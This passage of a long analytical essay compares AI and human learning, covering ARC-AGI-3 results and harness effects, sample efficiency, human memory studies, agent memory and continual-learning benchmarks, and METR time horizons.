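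OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The weights and the games were the same in both runs, so the improvement came almost entirely from better memory within the session. This improvement closed about 70% of the gap between Sol and the average tester. Because the gap shrank this much when the model got more memory, it looks like a difference in degree.

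That month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared with Sol's 38.3%. But the article also says that Opus had quadrupled the previous record, Sol's 7.8% on the unpublished games. If Opus was also tested on those games, it faced a harder test and the comparison unfairly favors Sol.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model selected. ARC Prize also ran it with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, and it scored 99.9%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on 18 November that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%. Faisal's *ARC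 Prize 2026* (2026) gives the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| Result from | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
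| 4 December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9%. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that many reports compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score, so Constantin's headline overstates the harness's role. Sol scored only 38.3% with settings similar to the adapter's, and on easier games. Astra's near-perfect score therefore required both a better model and a better harness.

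Astra also needed less experience than people did. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it took fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only testers who finished the level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after models could solve the games, because models would need to explore more.

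Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game. The entry "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", for example, records a plan as a series of changes to coloured mechanisms. Other entries tracked the player's position or matched each control to its coordinates. The models in May failed to make this step from observation to plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also says that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and calls this the key question.

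Smaller systems can do much of this too. In ARC Prize's competition, which limits computing power and bars internet access, the winning team scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents used short bursts of moves to test guesses about a game, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The entry did not train any weights on the test games.

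So a network with fixed weights can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game and use them well. This refutes the simplest version of the claim that people learn new tasks and models don't. It doesn't refute Byrnes's own claim, because he allowed that models might match what human geniuses could work out in a minute, and an eight-minute game is closer to that than to years of study.

### Whose memory is it?

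Astra's score depends heavily on the harness, so whether it learned the games as well as people did depends on whether the harness counts as part of the learner. People also use tools to learn, and a student who looks something up in her own notebook still gets credit for knowing how to find it.

ARC Prize's testers had no notebook and couldn't run code, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A model in the standard harness is roughly like a tester who forgets her reasoning after every move and has only her last few comments to go by. The adapter lets the model keep its reasoning, as every tester could. It may well give the model more than the testers had, since human working memory is so small and the model can reread long stretches of its earlier work. Neither harness matches the testers' conditions, and ARC Prize has not reported how people would do if they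 had to rely on notes alone.

Keeping a record of the game seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter presumably had little private reasoning to preserve at the "none" setting, so most of the benefit probably came from keeping Astra's earlier moves and messages.

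ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all companies' models alike and that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games with it. This defense has some merit, because deciding what to write down for later is a skill, and a model that does it badly will also do badly in many jobs. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that models can do it fairly well, and that much of the gap between the two harnesses can close without changing the harness.

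Other harnesses contain more than memory. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* report takes this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to new games. Part of the skill came from the researchers, who had supplied a strategy that suited some games.

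The Schema harness, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced in July in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, is harder to classify. It has the model write a game's rules as a computer program, check the program's predictions against everything seen so far, and plan its moves inside the program. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it reached 99% on the public games. Whenever the first model scored below 80 on a game, the second also tried it and the better score counted, whereas human testers got one attempt. A month later, NVIDIA (2026) reported raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system. Schema in effect tells the model to form a theory and test it, which a good teacher might advise in almost any subject. But its designers knew what the games were like, and the human testers got no advice.

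In his reply to OpenAI, quoted by The Decoder, Chollet rules out any harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that all of a company's customers can use, as long as the company reports the settings and the cost. This rule seems right, and it fits the comparison with a notebook. Someone who fills a blank notebook gets the credit for what is in it, but if the notebook came with a method for passing the exam, whoever wrote the method deserves some of the credit. By Chollet's rule, the adapter counts as part of the learner because OpenAI uses the same kind of memory in ChatGPT.

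The freight company has less reason to care, since it would buy the model and the harness together. It should still ask who wrote the harness and for which tasks. If engineers built it around last year's shipping problems, the system's score on those problems is weak evidence of how it will handle a new one.

### How much experience a learner needs

Counting actions leaves out everything that a player learned before the game began. Estimates of how much speech children hear vary a lot. At ten million words a year, which is towards the high end, a child would hear 100 million words by the age of ten. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than ten trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

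The comparison is rough, because a child also learns from sight, touch and other people's reactions, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. The model also ends up with some command of dozens of languages and of medicine, law and programming, which no ten-year-old has. But these differences seem unlikely to account for a factor of 100,000, and the child's grasp of everyday language is excellent. During this early period, people seem to learn far more from each example, which is called sample efficiency.

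DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players at the strategy game StarCraft II after each version of the program had practised for the equivalent of up to 200 years, or about 1.75 million hours. A professional who plays ten hours a day for ten years practises for 36,500 hours, about a fiftieth as long. Critics of such systems argue that AlphaStar matched the professionals' skill but not their intelligence, because it learned much less from each game. In a live rematch, one of the professionals won partly by repeating a raid that AlphaStar kept responding to in the same poor way.

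Chen and colleagues' example of two chess masters, one who learned slowly and one who learned quickly, who end up equally good, suggests that this confuses having an ability with how it was acquired. That answer is correct if the question is whether AlphaStar could play StarCraft or whether a language model can write a contract. Training time is then a concern for the developer, who can spread the cost over every copy of the model.

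The answer is much weaker as a defence of general intelligence. Suppose both chess masters are learning an unfamiliar board game for a tournament next month. Knowing only their histories, most people would bet on the one who learned chess in a year. The slow master is slow only by human standards. He probably learned to use a new phone in an afternoon, so his ten years at chess don't show that a mind could need thousands of times more experience than people do at everything and still be generally intelligent.

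The opposing view is that learning speed is part of what intelligence means. The *ARC-AGI-3* report traces its approach to a 2019 paper in which Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, and ARC Prize's definition of general intelligence requires learning as efficiently as people do. On this view, AlphaStar's skill was learned slowly and shows little intelligence, just as a large fortune doesn't show a high income. The disagreement with Chen and colleagues is partly about the meaning of "intelligence", but it also has a practical side. If tasks never changed, a system that had already learned them all would not need to learn quickly. But if Sutton is right that the world is too big for any agent to master in advance, learning speed matters a great deal.

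Results from ARC-AGI-3 complicate both positions. Astra presumably needed an enormous amount of training, but it then learned each new game from fewer actions than most of the testers who succeeded. A learner can therefore acquire general abilities very inefficiently but use them efficiently to learn something small. Sutskever's contrast between the two programming students doesn't allow for this, because he expected the heavily drilled student to do worse on new things.

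Developers may have trained their models on similar games, though. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, which consisted of static puzzles on coloured grids. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on the second of these tests, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. ARC Prize made the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones to reduce this risk. If Astra was still trained on thousands of similar games, its low number of actions would partly reflect that training. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games too, but not thousands of games designed to resemble the test.

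Some results suggest that networks don't always need so much data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from random weights on about a thousand puzzles, without any text from the internet. After an hour and a half on one graphics card, it solved 44% of the first ARC-AGI test and 7% of the second. On the second test, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives 24% as the best score in the 2025 competition, and by December 2026 Faisal had reported 35.69% on the public leaderboard for a network of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch. These puzzles are an easy case for small networks because, as Vakde notes, every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. But the gains came from better methods rather than more data. If only better methods can close the gap with people, then today's training methods differ in kind from human learning in the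 resource sense, but machines in general may not.

The score doesn't include the cost of thinking. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed, and it estimates that the electricity used by a tester's brain cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra learned more from each move than most of these testers did, but it cost far more per game at September 2026 prices.

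### From a game to a profession

A trainee who works full time for six months puts in about 1,000 hours, more than 7,000 times as long as a typical successful attempt at one of these games. The games also differ from a job in that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, the screen changes when the player finishes a level, and players can undo moves or restart a level. ARC Prize itself says that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format" and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

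This leaves out some of what made the freight clerk's discovery about the depot difficult. Mislabelled pallets before a public holiday turn up only a few times a year, among many shipments that go missing for other reasons. The clerk gets no confirmation that the theory is right, and testing it might delay a customer's goods. The clerk also has to notice that there is something to explain, whereas a player in ARC-AGI-3 knows that each game has a solution and that the clues are on the screen. Patel's editors faced an even vaguer problem, because no rule defines what an audience will like.

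Marcus expects models to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answer. Recent mathematics fits the second prediction. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers think AI's recent proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis drew on the same abilities as the games, including planning, memory and exploration. Those problems are much harder than any puzzle game, so models can clearly work out far more than eight-minute problems. But a proof is either valid or not, and mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely.

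The technical report made a stronger claim in April, that models' reasoning works only in fields where they have enough knowledge and exact feedback. The games have since cast doubt on the need for knowledge, because their designers removed nearly everything a model could know in advance. They provide little evidence on the need for feedback, because a game responds to every move. A profession often provides neither the knowledge nor the feedback, at least for the things a trainee most needs to learn about a particular workplace. People who solve new puzzles quickly often learn jobs quickly too, but nobody has shown that the same is true of models. To find out, researchers would have to give a model a job with unfamiliar rules and late, unreliable feedback, and see whether it improved over a few months.

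## Keeping and building on what was learned

Improving at a job over several months also means connecting things noticed at different times. Suppose the freight clerk notices in May that one haulier never scans its pallets, and hears in October that the depot has hired temporary staff. When shipments go missing in December, the clerk can connect these facts and guess the cause. People who see a difference in kind often say that human reasoning builds on earlier observations like this over months, while a model starts afresh in every session. A model's weights do stay the same between sessions unless they are updated, but it can also carry information forward in a longer context window or in external notes, and people retain less than the comparison suggests.

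### How much people keep

People forget most of what they learn, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much faster he could relearn them. If a list took him 1,000 seconds at first and 660 later, he had saved 34%. He saved 58% after 20 minutes, 44% after an hour, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. Ebbinghaus tested only himself, and people remember meaningful material far better than nonsense. But lists he could no longer recite were still easier to relearn, so they had left a trace in his memory, whereas a deleted note leaves none.

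Sleep affects how much people remember. In 1924 John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach had two students learn lists of ten syllables. Eight hours later the students recalled more than half of a list if they had slept and about a tenth if they had stayed awake. Sleep might have helped only because the students met nothing new that they could confuse with the syllables. That explanation is harder to apply to a 2007 experiment by Björn Rasch and colleagues, in which people learned the positions of matching cards in a room that smelled of roses. They remembered 97% of what they had learned after a night when the researchers released the same smell during deep sleep, and 86% after a night without it. The smell presumably prompted the brain to replay the memories, as the theory of complementary learning systems would predict.

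People also keep notes on long projects. Charles Darwin filled notebooks during the roughly twenty years he worked on his theory of evolution before publishing it. He made it a rule to write down at once any fact that went against his conclusions, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. A fair comparison is therefore between a person who has both notes and a brain that changes, and a model that has only notes in ordinary use.

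### A longer context

The simplest way for a model to keep everything is to leave it in the context window. Nothing gets reworded, and the model can compare any two entries, such as the haulier in May and the staff in October. However, six months of the clerk's cases would not fit in even the largest windows. It is also expensive, because the model has to read the history again for every case. Lerma-Torres (2026), in *Human-Like Lifelong Memory*, puts the price of reading a million tokens in early 2026 at between $0.30 and $5, depending on the model. At the top price, reading a million tokens for each of 60 cases a day would cost $300 a day before any discount for repeated text.

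A model can also become worse at using the information in its history as that history grows. Lerma-Torres cites a 2025 study in which length alone cut performance by up to 85%, even when the model had retrieved the right information. Newer models still have some of this trouble. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test in which models play the same long board game repeatedly, aiming for 21 objectives. In August 2026 Epoch AI compared compacting the history at 250,000 tokens with letting it grow to around 900,000. GPT-5.5 reached nearly three more objectives with the shorter history. Of the five models tested, only Claude Fable 5 did better with the longer one, by about two and a half objectives. This suggests that developers can train a model to use a longer history.

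### Notes that go out of date

External notes have no practical size limit, because the harness copies only what seems relevant into the context window. But the notes contain only what somebody thought worth recording at the time. If nobody wrote down in May that the haulier skipped its scans, searching the notes in December won't reveal it.

Notes can also hurt an agent's performance when the world changes. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that had to pick the right tool for each of 160 tasks. For a while one tool worked, and the agent recorded its successes. Then the correct tool changed without warning. After the change, an agent with append-only memory, which never removes records, succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory. Replacing old records with new ones did no better than append-only memory. The agent recorded only successes,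 and it had few new successes to record while it kept choosing the old tool.

Suppose an agent retrieves an outdated record from memory with probability ξ and follows it with probability η. Outdated records then spoil a share ξη of its tasks. Memory does more harm than good if ξη is greater than b, the benefit from records that are still correct. For example, if an agent sees an outdated record in 60% of tasks and follows it half the time, it loses 30% of its tasks, so the correct records have to add more than 30 percentage points for memory to help.

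Zhou and colleagues' method, TEPA, files each record under a key such as the type of task. It counts how often later results support or contradict the record, and moves it to an archive once too many contradict it. This raised the success rate to 95% after the change. Most of the remaining failures came just after the change, before enough contradictions had built up.

The agent in these simulations followed fixed rules and used no language model, so the result shows what a bad memory can do to an agent that trusts it, but not how far a language model would trust it. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer questions about facts that had changed. It got 58% right with append-only memory and 89% with either TEPA or simple replacement. *When Memory Lies* (2026) compared a language model's results with and without memory, though it used GPT-4o,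 a model from 2024. The GPT-4o agent had to find its way through a space with deadly hazards. When it trusted outdated memories of the layout, it succeeded in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%. With no memory, it succeeded in 28.8% and died in 28.0%.

Software can find and replace an outdated fact fairly easily. The conclusions an agent drew from the fact are harder to find, and they matter most for building on earlier thinking. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured the effect of correcting a fact in an agent's memory but leaving a conclusion that depended on it. The agent answered 90.7% of questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when the researchers also removed the conclusion. The longer they waited to correct the fact, the more conclusions the agent had built on it, and the less the correction helped.

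*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends overwriting notes about facts that change, such as addresses and schedules, because an agent that finds the old and new versions together may average them or pick the wrong one. However, *AMBER* (2026) found that when agents that use websites rewrote their notes at each step, they soon lost the error messages they had received. Only a quarter of runs still had such a message in memory at the second step, and fewer than 1% at the fifth. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times when they only added to their notes. The two findings are compatible because a customer may move house, but it will always be true that a website rejected a particular entry. Taking good notes therefore requires some expertise, because the note-taker has to know which facts are likely to change.

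### Changing the weights

A lesson that training puts into the weights can affect every later answer without being looked up, but its exact wording, date and source are usually lost. Han and colleagues point out that a lesson stored this way is also hard to find again, so correcting or deleting it may damage something else. New training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, and *Transformer* reports that this may be worse in larger language models.

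A popular way to limit the damage is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with a 2,000 by 2,000 grid of weights W, or four million in all, LoRA uses W + BA, where B is 2,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 2,000. Training changes only the 32,000 numbers in B and A, and removing them restores the original model exactly. The small size also limits how much the addition can do. Transformer says that LoRA works for small updates but can't handle larger changes of skill.

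Training an addition for every new document would be slow. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a second network that reads a document and produces the numbers for the addition in one step. To train this network, the researchers compare the answers of two copies of a language model, one with the document in its context window and one with only the addition. They adjust the network until the answers match, and it can then convert documents it has never seen. The main tests used a model with about two billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. Using the addition, the model could find a fact hidden in a text more than four times as long as its context window. But because the training copies what a model does with the document in its window, the method should give at best roughly the understanding the model would get from reading. It saves space and rereading, but does little to answer Byrnes's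 doubt that a model can build new concepts from a textbook.

*Titans* (2025), from Google Research, adds a small memory network whose weights change as the model processes text, while the main network stays frozen during use. For each piece of text, the model computes a key, which works as a label, and a value, which is the content to store. The memory network predicts the value from the key. A large error counts as a surprise, and the memory network changes its weights to reduce the error.

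Suppose the memory is a single number M that starts at 0 and predicts v as M × k. Its error is (Mk − v)², and the slope of the error is 2k(Mk − v). If k = 1 and v = 3, the slope is −6, and a step of size 0.25 moves M to 1.5. When the same pair comes up again, the slope is only −3, and M moves to 2.25. The pair is half as surprising the second time and changes the memory half as much. The real network also carries some of the surprise from a striking event over to the text that follows, and gradually fades old content to make room.

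Titans handled texts of more than two million tokens and did better than transformers with the same context window. The largest version had about 760 million weights. *Titans Revisited* (2025), which rebuilt the model, confirmed that its memory recovers information that is otherwise lost when software splits a text into chunks. It also found that updating the memory was not enough for meaningful learning during use if the main network stayed frozen. Titans is therefore better evidence about remembering a long text than about improving at a job.

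*Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, has different parts of a network learn at different speeds. For example, three blocks of weights might update after every 10, 1,000 and 100,000 tokens. While the model reads 100,000 tokens, the fastest block changes 10,000 times, so it picks up new information quickly and soon overwrites it. The slowest block changes once, in response to all 100,000 tokens, so it mostly keeps what recurs. This resembles the brain's division between a fast-learning hippocampus and a slow-learning neocortex, but with intermediate speeds as well. The researchers combined this method with a memory like that of Titans in a model called Hope, which beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. They argue that forgetting is a natural result of compression, because a network of limited size has to drop some information to store more. If so, any network of fixed size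 will forget, though a better update schedule can improve the choice of what it drops.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning already existed and that the researchers were probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". People still have to supply organized training data and plan which parts of the model to update. Liu thinks human-level learning would require a system to collect its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add the lesson without overwriting old ones. Nested Learning's benchmarks did not test whether Hope could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Hope also had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead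 author, said he doubted it was enough for continual learning.

Liu's complaint about neat packages may be the easiest to meet. *UniMem* (2026) first saves new experiences as external records, then groups those that recur and turns each group into new trainable parts of the model. It does this without being given the boundaries between tasks. This is closer to consolidation than anything in an ordinary chatbot, but sorting experiences by how often they recur does not yet amount to working out which problem to solve.

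AI companies already change their models' weights with each release, but a model shared by all their customers would probably never learn about one customer's depot. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short blog essay, objects to monthly releases trained on users' sessions for much the same reason. A freight company could in principle have its own LoRA addition retrained every week, but it would then need someone to do the work that Liu says people still have to do.

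### Do models improve with practice?

Earlier tasks can help with later ones only if they have something in common, and many tests aren't designed to ensure this. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary task sequences with linked ones, in which the solution to an early task is deliberately useful later. Wizwand's leaderboard *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)* lists the study's programming results from June 2026. In the linked sequences, a plain agent solved 44.8% of problems, one with a simple system that retrieves past experiences solved 62.5%, and one with the researchers' own memory system, MemProbe, solved 66.7%. In the ordinary sequences, one memory system scored 44.5%, slightly below the plain agent. Memory can clearly help, but tests with unrelated tasks may not show it. Shu and colleagues also found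 that memory sometimes made agents worse at new tasks.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has 301 problems in six sequences, each with a hidden pattern to discover. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent earns more reward by using fewer of its 15 permitted queries, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the designers reorganise the database, which makes some of that knowledge wrong.

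The researchers run each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with a fresh start for every problem, to separate learning from ability. The normalised gain is the improvement with memory as a share of the largest improvement possible, (r₁ − r₀)/(m − r₀), where r₁ is the average reward with memory, r₀ the average without it, and m the highest possible reward. A system that scores 0.30 without memory and 0.475 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.175/0.70, or 25%.

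That is about what the best system achieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% by simply keeping the whole history in its context window, and 18.2% when it had to rely on its own notes. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most, at about $63 per run. Agents often held on to early wrong beliefs despite contradictory feedback. Keeping everything may have worked better partly because the sequences were short. The longest has 120 problems, far fewer than the clerk handles in a week.

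These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed no newer ones in late November. Snorkel AI was also still working on human scores for some of the tasks. Nobody knows what gain a person would get, so it's unclear whether 25% is low by comparison.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to real work. It has 120 sequences of five assignments, set in 89 professional roles. In one, an engineer reviews an old chip design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the repairs, gets security approval and writes a notice for customers, with each assignment using results from earlier ones. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences. However, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist to pass an assignment, and a failure forfeits the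 rest of the sequence. The test did not include runs without memory, so the low scores may reflect the difficulty of the work more than poor learning.

Epoch AI's board game test gives the best evidence on recent models, because people have played it under similar conditions. It uses part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure game in which a player explores a wilderness. That part takes an experienced person two to four hours. A model plays it ten times, and only the last two games count. Its context fills up repeatedly over the ten games, so it depends on notes to keep specific lessons.

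In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games. They kept making the same tactical mistakes and rarely tried new decks of cards. Auditors who examined the test that month found that models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them.

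By October this had changed. Epoch AI measures learning as the difference between a model's score when it gets ten games and its score when it gets only two. Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives out of 21 in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch says more capable models also take better notes. Since GPT-6 Astra's release in September, the best models have scored above the median person on average, and have occasionally matched the best of the 13 people who completed the experiment. Astra's first results relied on a single powerful card, which the top human player had also used. Epoch then banned the card.

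Ten games would take a person 20 to 40 hours, about a working week. So some models with fixed weights can now improve over what would be a week of practice for a person, which none did in July. But more practice hasn't helped much. Epoch tried 18 games and stopped using that many in September because the extra ones had so little effect. The progress since July has come mostly from better models, and nobody has shown a model that keeps improving for months.

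### What H.M. shows about memory and intelligence

A person who cannot form new lasting memories seems to be in a similar position to a model with fixed weights. Henry Molaison, the patient known as H.M., was 27 when he had his operation in 1953. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, above the average of 100 and slightly above his score before surgery. He spoke normally and could follow a conversation. Once, when Brenda Milner asked him to remember the number 584, he kept it in mind for several minutes with an elaborate scheme of sums, but he forgot both soon after his attention moved on. He would reread the same magazines without finding them familiar.

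Defenders of machine intelligence can use H.M.'s case as a counterexample of the sort that Chen and colleagues favour. H.M. had general intelligence after the operation but couldn't form new conscious memories, so general intelligence does not require this ability. The argument is valid, and H.M. was clearly intelligent.

But H.M.'s case shows less about models than it seems to, because his brain kept changing. He learned motor skills, could draw the floor plan of a house he moved into after the operation, and picked up a few facts about people who became famous later. A model with frozen weights lacks even this slow learning. H.M. had also developed his intelligence over 27 years with a normal memory, so his case, like Stephen Hawking's, doesn't show that intelligence could develop without the missing ability. Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that a model did its learning in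 training.

In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had suffered damage to the hippocampus, one at birth, one at age four and one at age nine. They could hardly remember the events of a day. Yet they had gone to ordinary schools, learned to speak and read, and knew about as much about the world as many of their classmates. So people can apparently even develop intelligence without a normal memory for events, though presumably not without some process that permanently changes the brain. None of them could live independently, because they lost their way and forgot appointments.

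H.M. could not do most jobs either. In the 1960s he worked at a rehabilitation centre, fixing cigarette lighters to cardboard displays. After six months he couldn't describe the work or the place. An IQ test doesn't detect this problem, because it takes only an hour or two and requires nothing that the person learned last week. A clerk with H.M.'s memory could understand each customer's complaint but wouldn't know what the company had promised that customer yesterday. H.M. counts as generally intelligent if intelligence is what a person can work out at a given moment, but not if it means being able to do nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can, including learning a new job.

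Notes can make up for some of this. The psychologist Barbara Wilson described a man known as J.C., who became severely amnesic after a brain haemorrhage while he was a law student. Over several years he built a system of diaries, lists and alarms that let him live alone. He did not become a lawyer, but he earned his living repairing chairs, a craft he could learn through practice even though he forgot the lessons. A model might do better than J.C. in a job that depends on notes, because it can read hundreds of pages in seconds and have them all available at once, while he could hold only a few items in working memory. But it might do worse at tasks where he relied on practice.

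### Can notes replace changed weights?

People who think notes are enough can point out that a database beats a brain in most respects. It stores more, doesn't fade, and can pass a lesson to a thousand copies of a model at once. A manager can check where an entry came from and correct it. Professionals already depend on such records, and we don't think less of a lawyer for looking up a statute. Much of what a new employee has to learn, such as that the depot often mislabels pallets, is easy to write down.

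The usual reply is that expertise is not a list of facts. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 of some 25 pieces correctly, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. His memory was no better in general, but years of play had taught him to see familiar groups of pieces as units. Lerma-Torres says that doctors similarly recognise most cases at a glance and reason step by step only about unusual ones. He also says that reading about a procedure leaves a much weaker impression than carrying it out and seeing the result. Expertise also affects which notes a person looks up. The clerk would think to look up the odd case from March only after noticing that a complaint in December resembles it.

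This argument is strong for people, who have to build knowledge into their brains because they can think about only a few things at once, but it is weaker for models. A model can consult thousands of notes at once, and training has already given it something like an expert's eye in many fields. Lerma-Torres compares a trained model to a competent adult who has just moved to a new city and lacks only local knowledge. Notes work well for local knowledge, but by Byrnes's argument they should work much less well in a field that is new to the model.

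Epoch AI's experiments come close to a direct test, because the researchers gave some models an expert's notes. In July, models given all the strategic advice an experienced player could think of completed only two to three and a half more of the 21 objectives, and still played far worse than that player. A later guide with exact steps to follow helped more, perhaps because it left less to the model's judgment. In October, practice and its own notes helped Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives. The settings differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the value of notes depends heavily on the model reading them.

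Notes can therefore probably replace weight changes when a lesson can be put into words and the model already understands the field, as in much office work. There is little evidence either way for skills that people acquire only through long practice. A proper test would compare one copy of a model given notes on six months of work with another copy trained on the same six months. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes weights, and the models in the Titans and Nested Learning experiments were too small for most jobs.

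## Pursuing a goal over weeks

A clerk who remembers six months of cases still has to use them. Suppose the freight company asks the clerk in January to reduce the number of missing shipments. That is too vague to work on, so the clerk chooses a narrower goal, such as getting one depot to label its pallets correctly. The clerk then has to keep working on this goal for weeks while 60 customers a day ask for other things. If the company decides in March to close the depot, the clerk has to revise the goal.

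Someone can be good at choosing a goal, holding to it or revising it, and bad at the others. A stubborn clerk, for example, holds to a goal well but revises it badly. Most tests of AI give the model a goal and check whether it got there, so they reveal something about how well it holds to a goal and changes plans along the way, but very little about how well it chooses one.

### What a time horizon measures

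The best-known measure of how models handle long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

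METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this number measures a task's difficulty, although people often take it for the length of time a model can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so a model that finishes a 16-hour task in three hours has not shown that it can keep going for two working days. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

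METR times experienced people who don't know the project, and compares them to new hires or freelancers. So a time horizon compares a model with the clerk in the first week, and leaves out whatever the clerk later learns about the depot. It also leaves out human failure, because METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that people always finish 16-hour tasks.

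### A constant failure rate

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, meaning it completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, and its risk of a fatal mistake is the same for each hour of human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then 0.5^(t/16). A 32-hour task contains two 16-hour stretches, so the model succeeds a quarter of the time. On a 40-hour task, or one working week, its chance is 0.5^2.5, about 18%. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 16 × log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 5 hours. On a three-month project of 500 hours, it would succeed less than once in a billion attempts.

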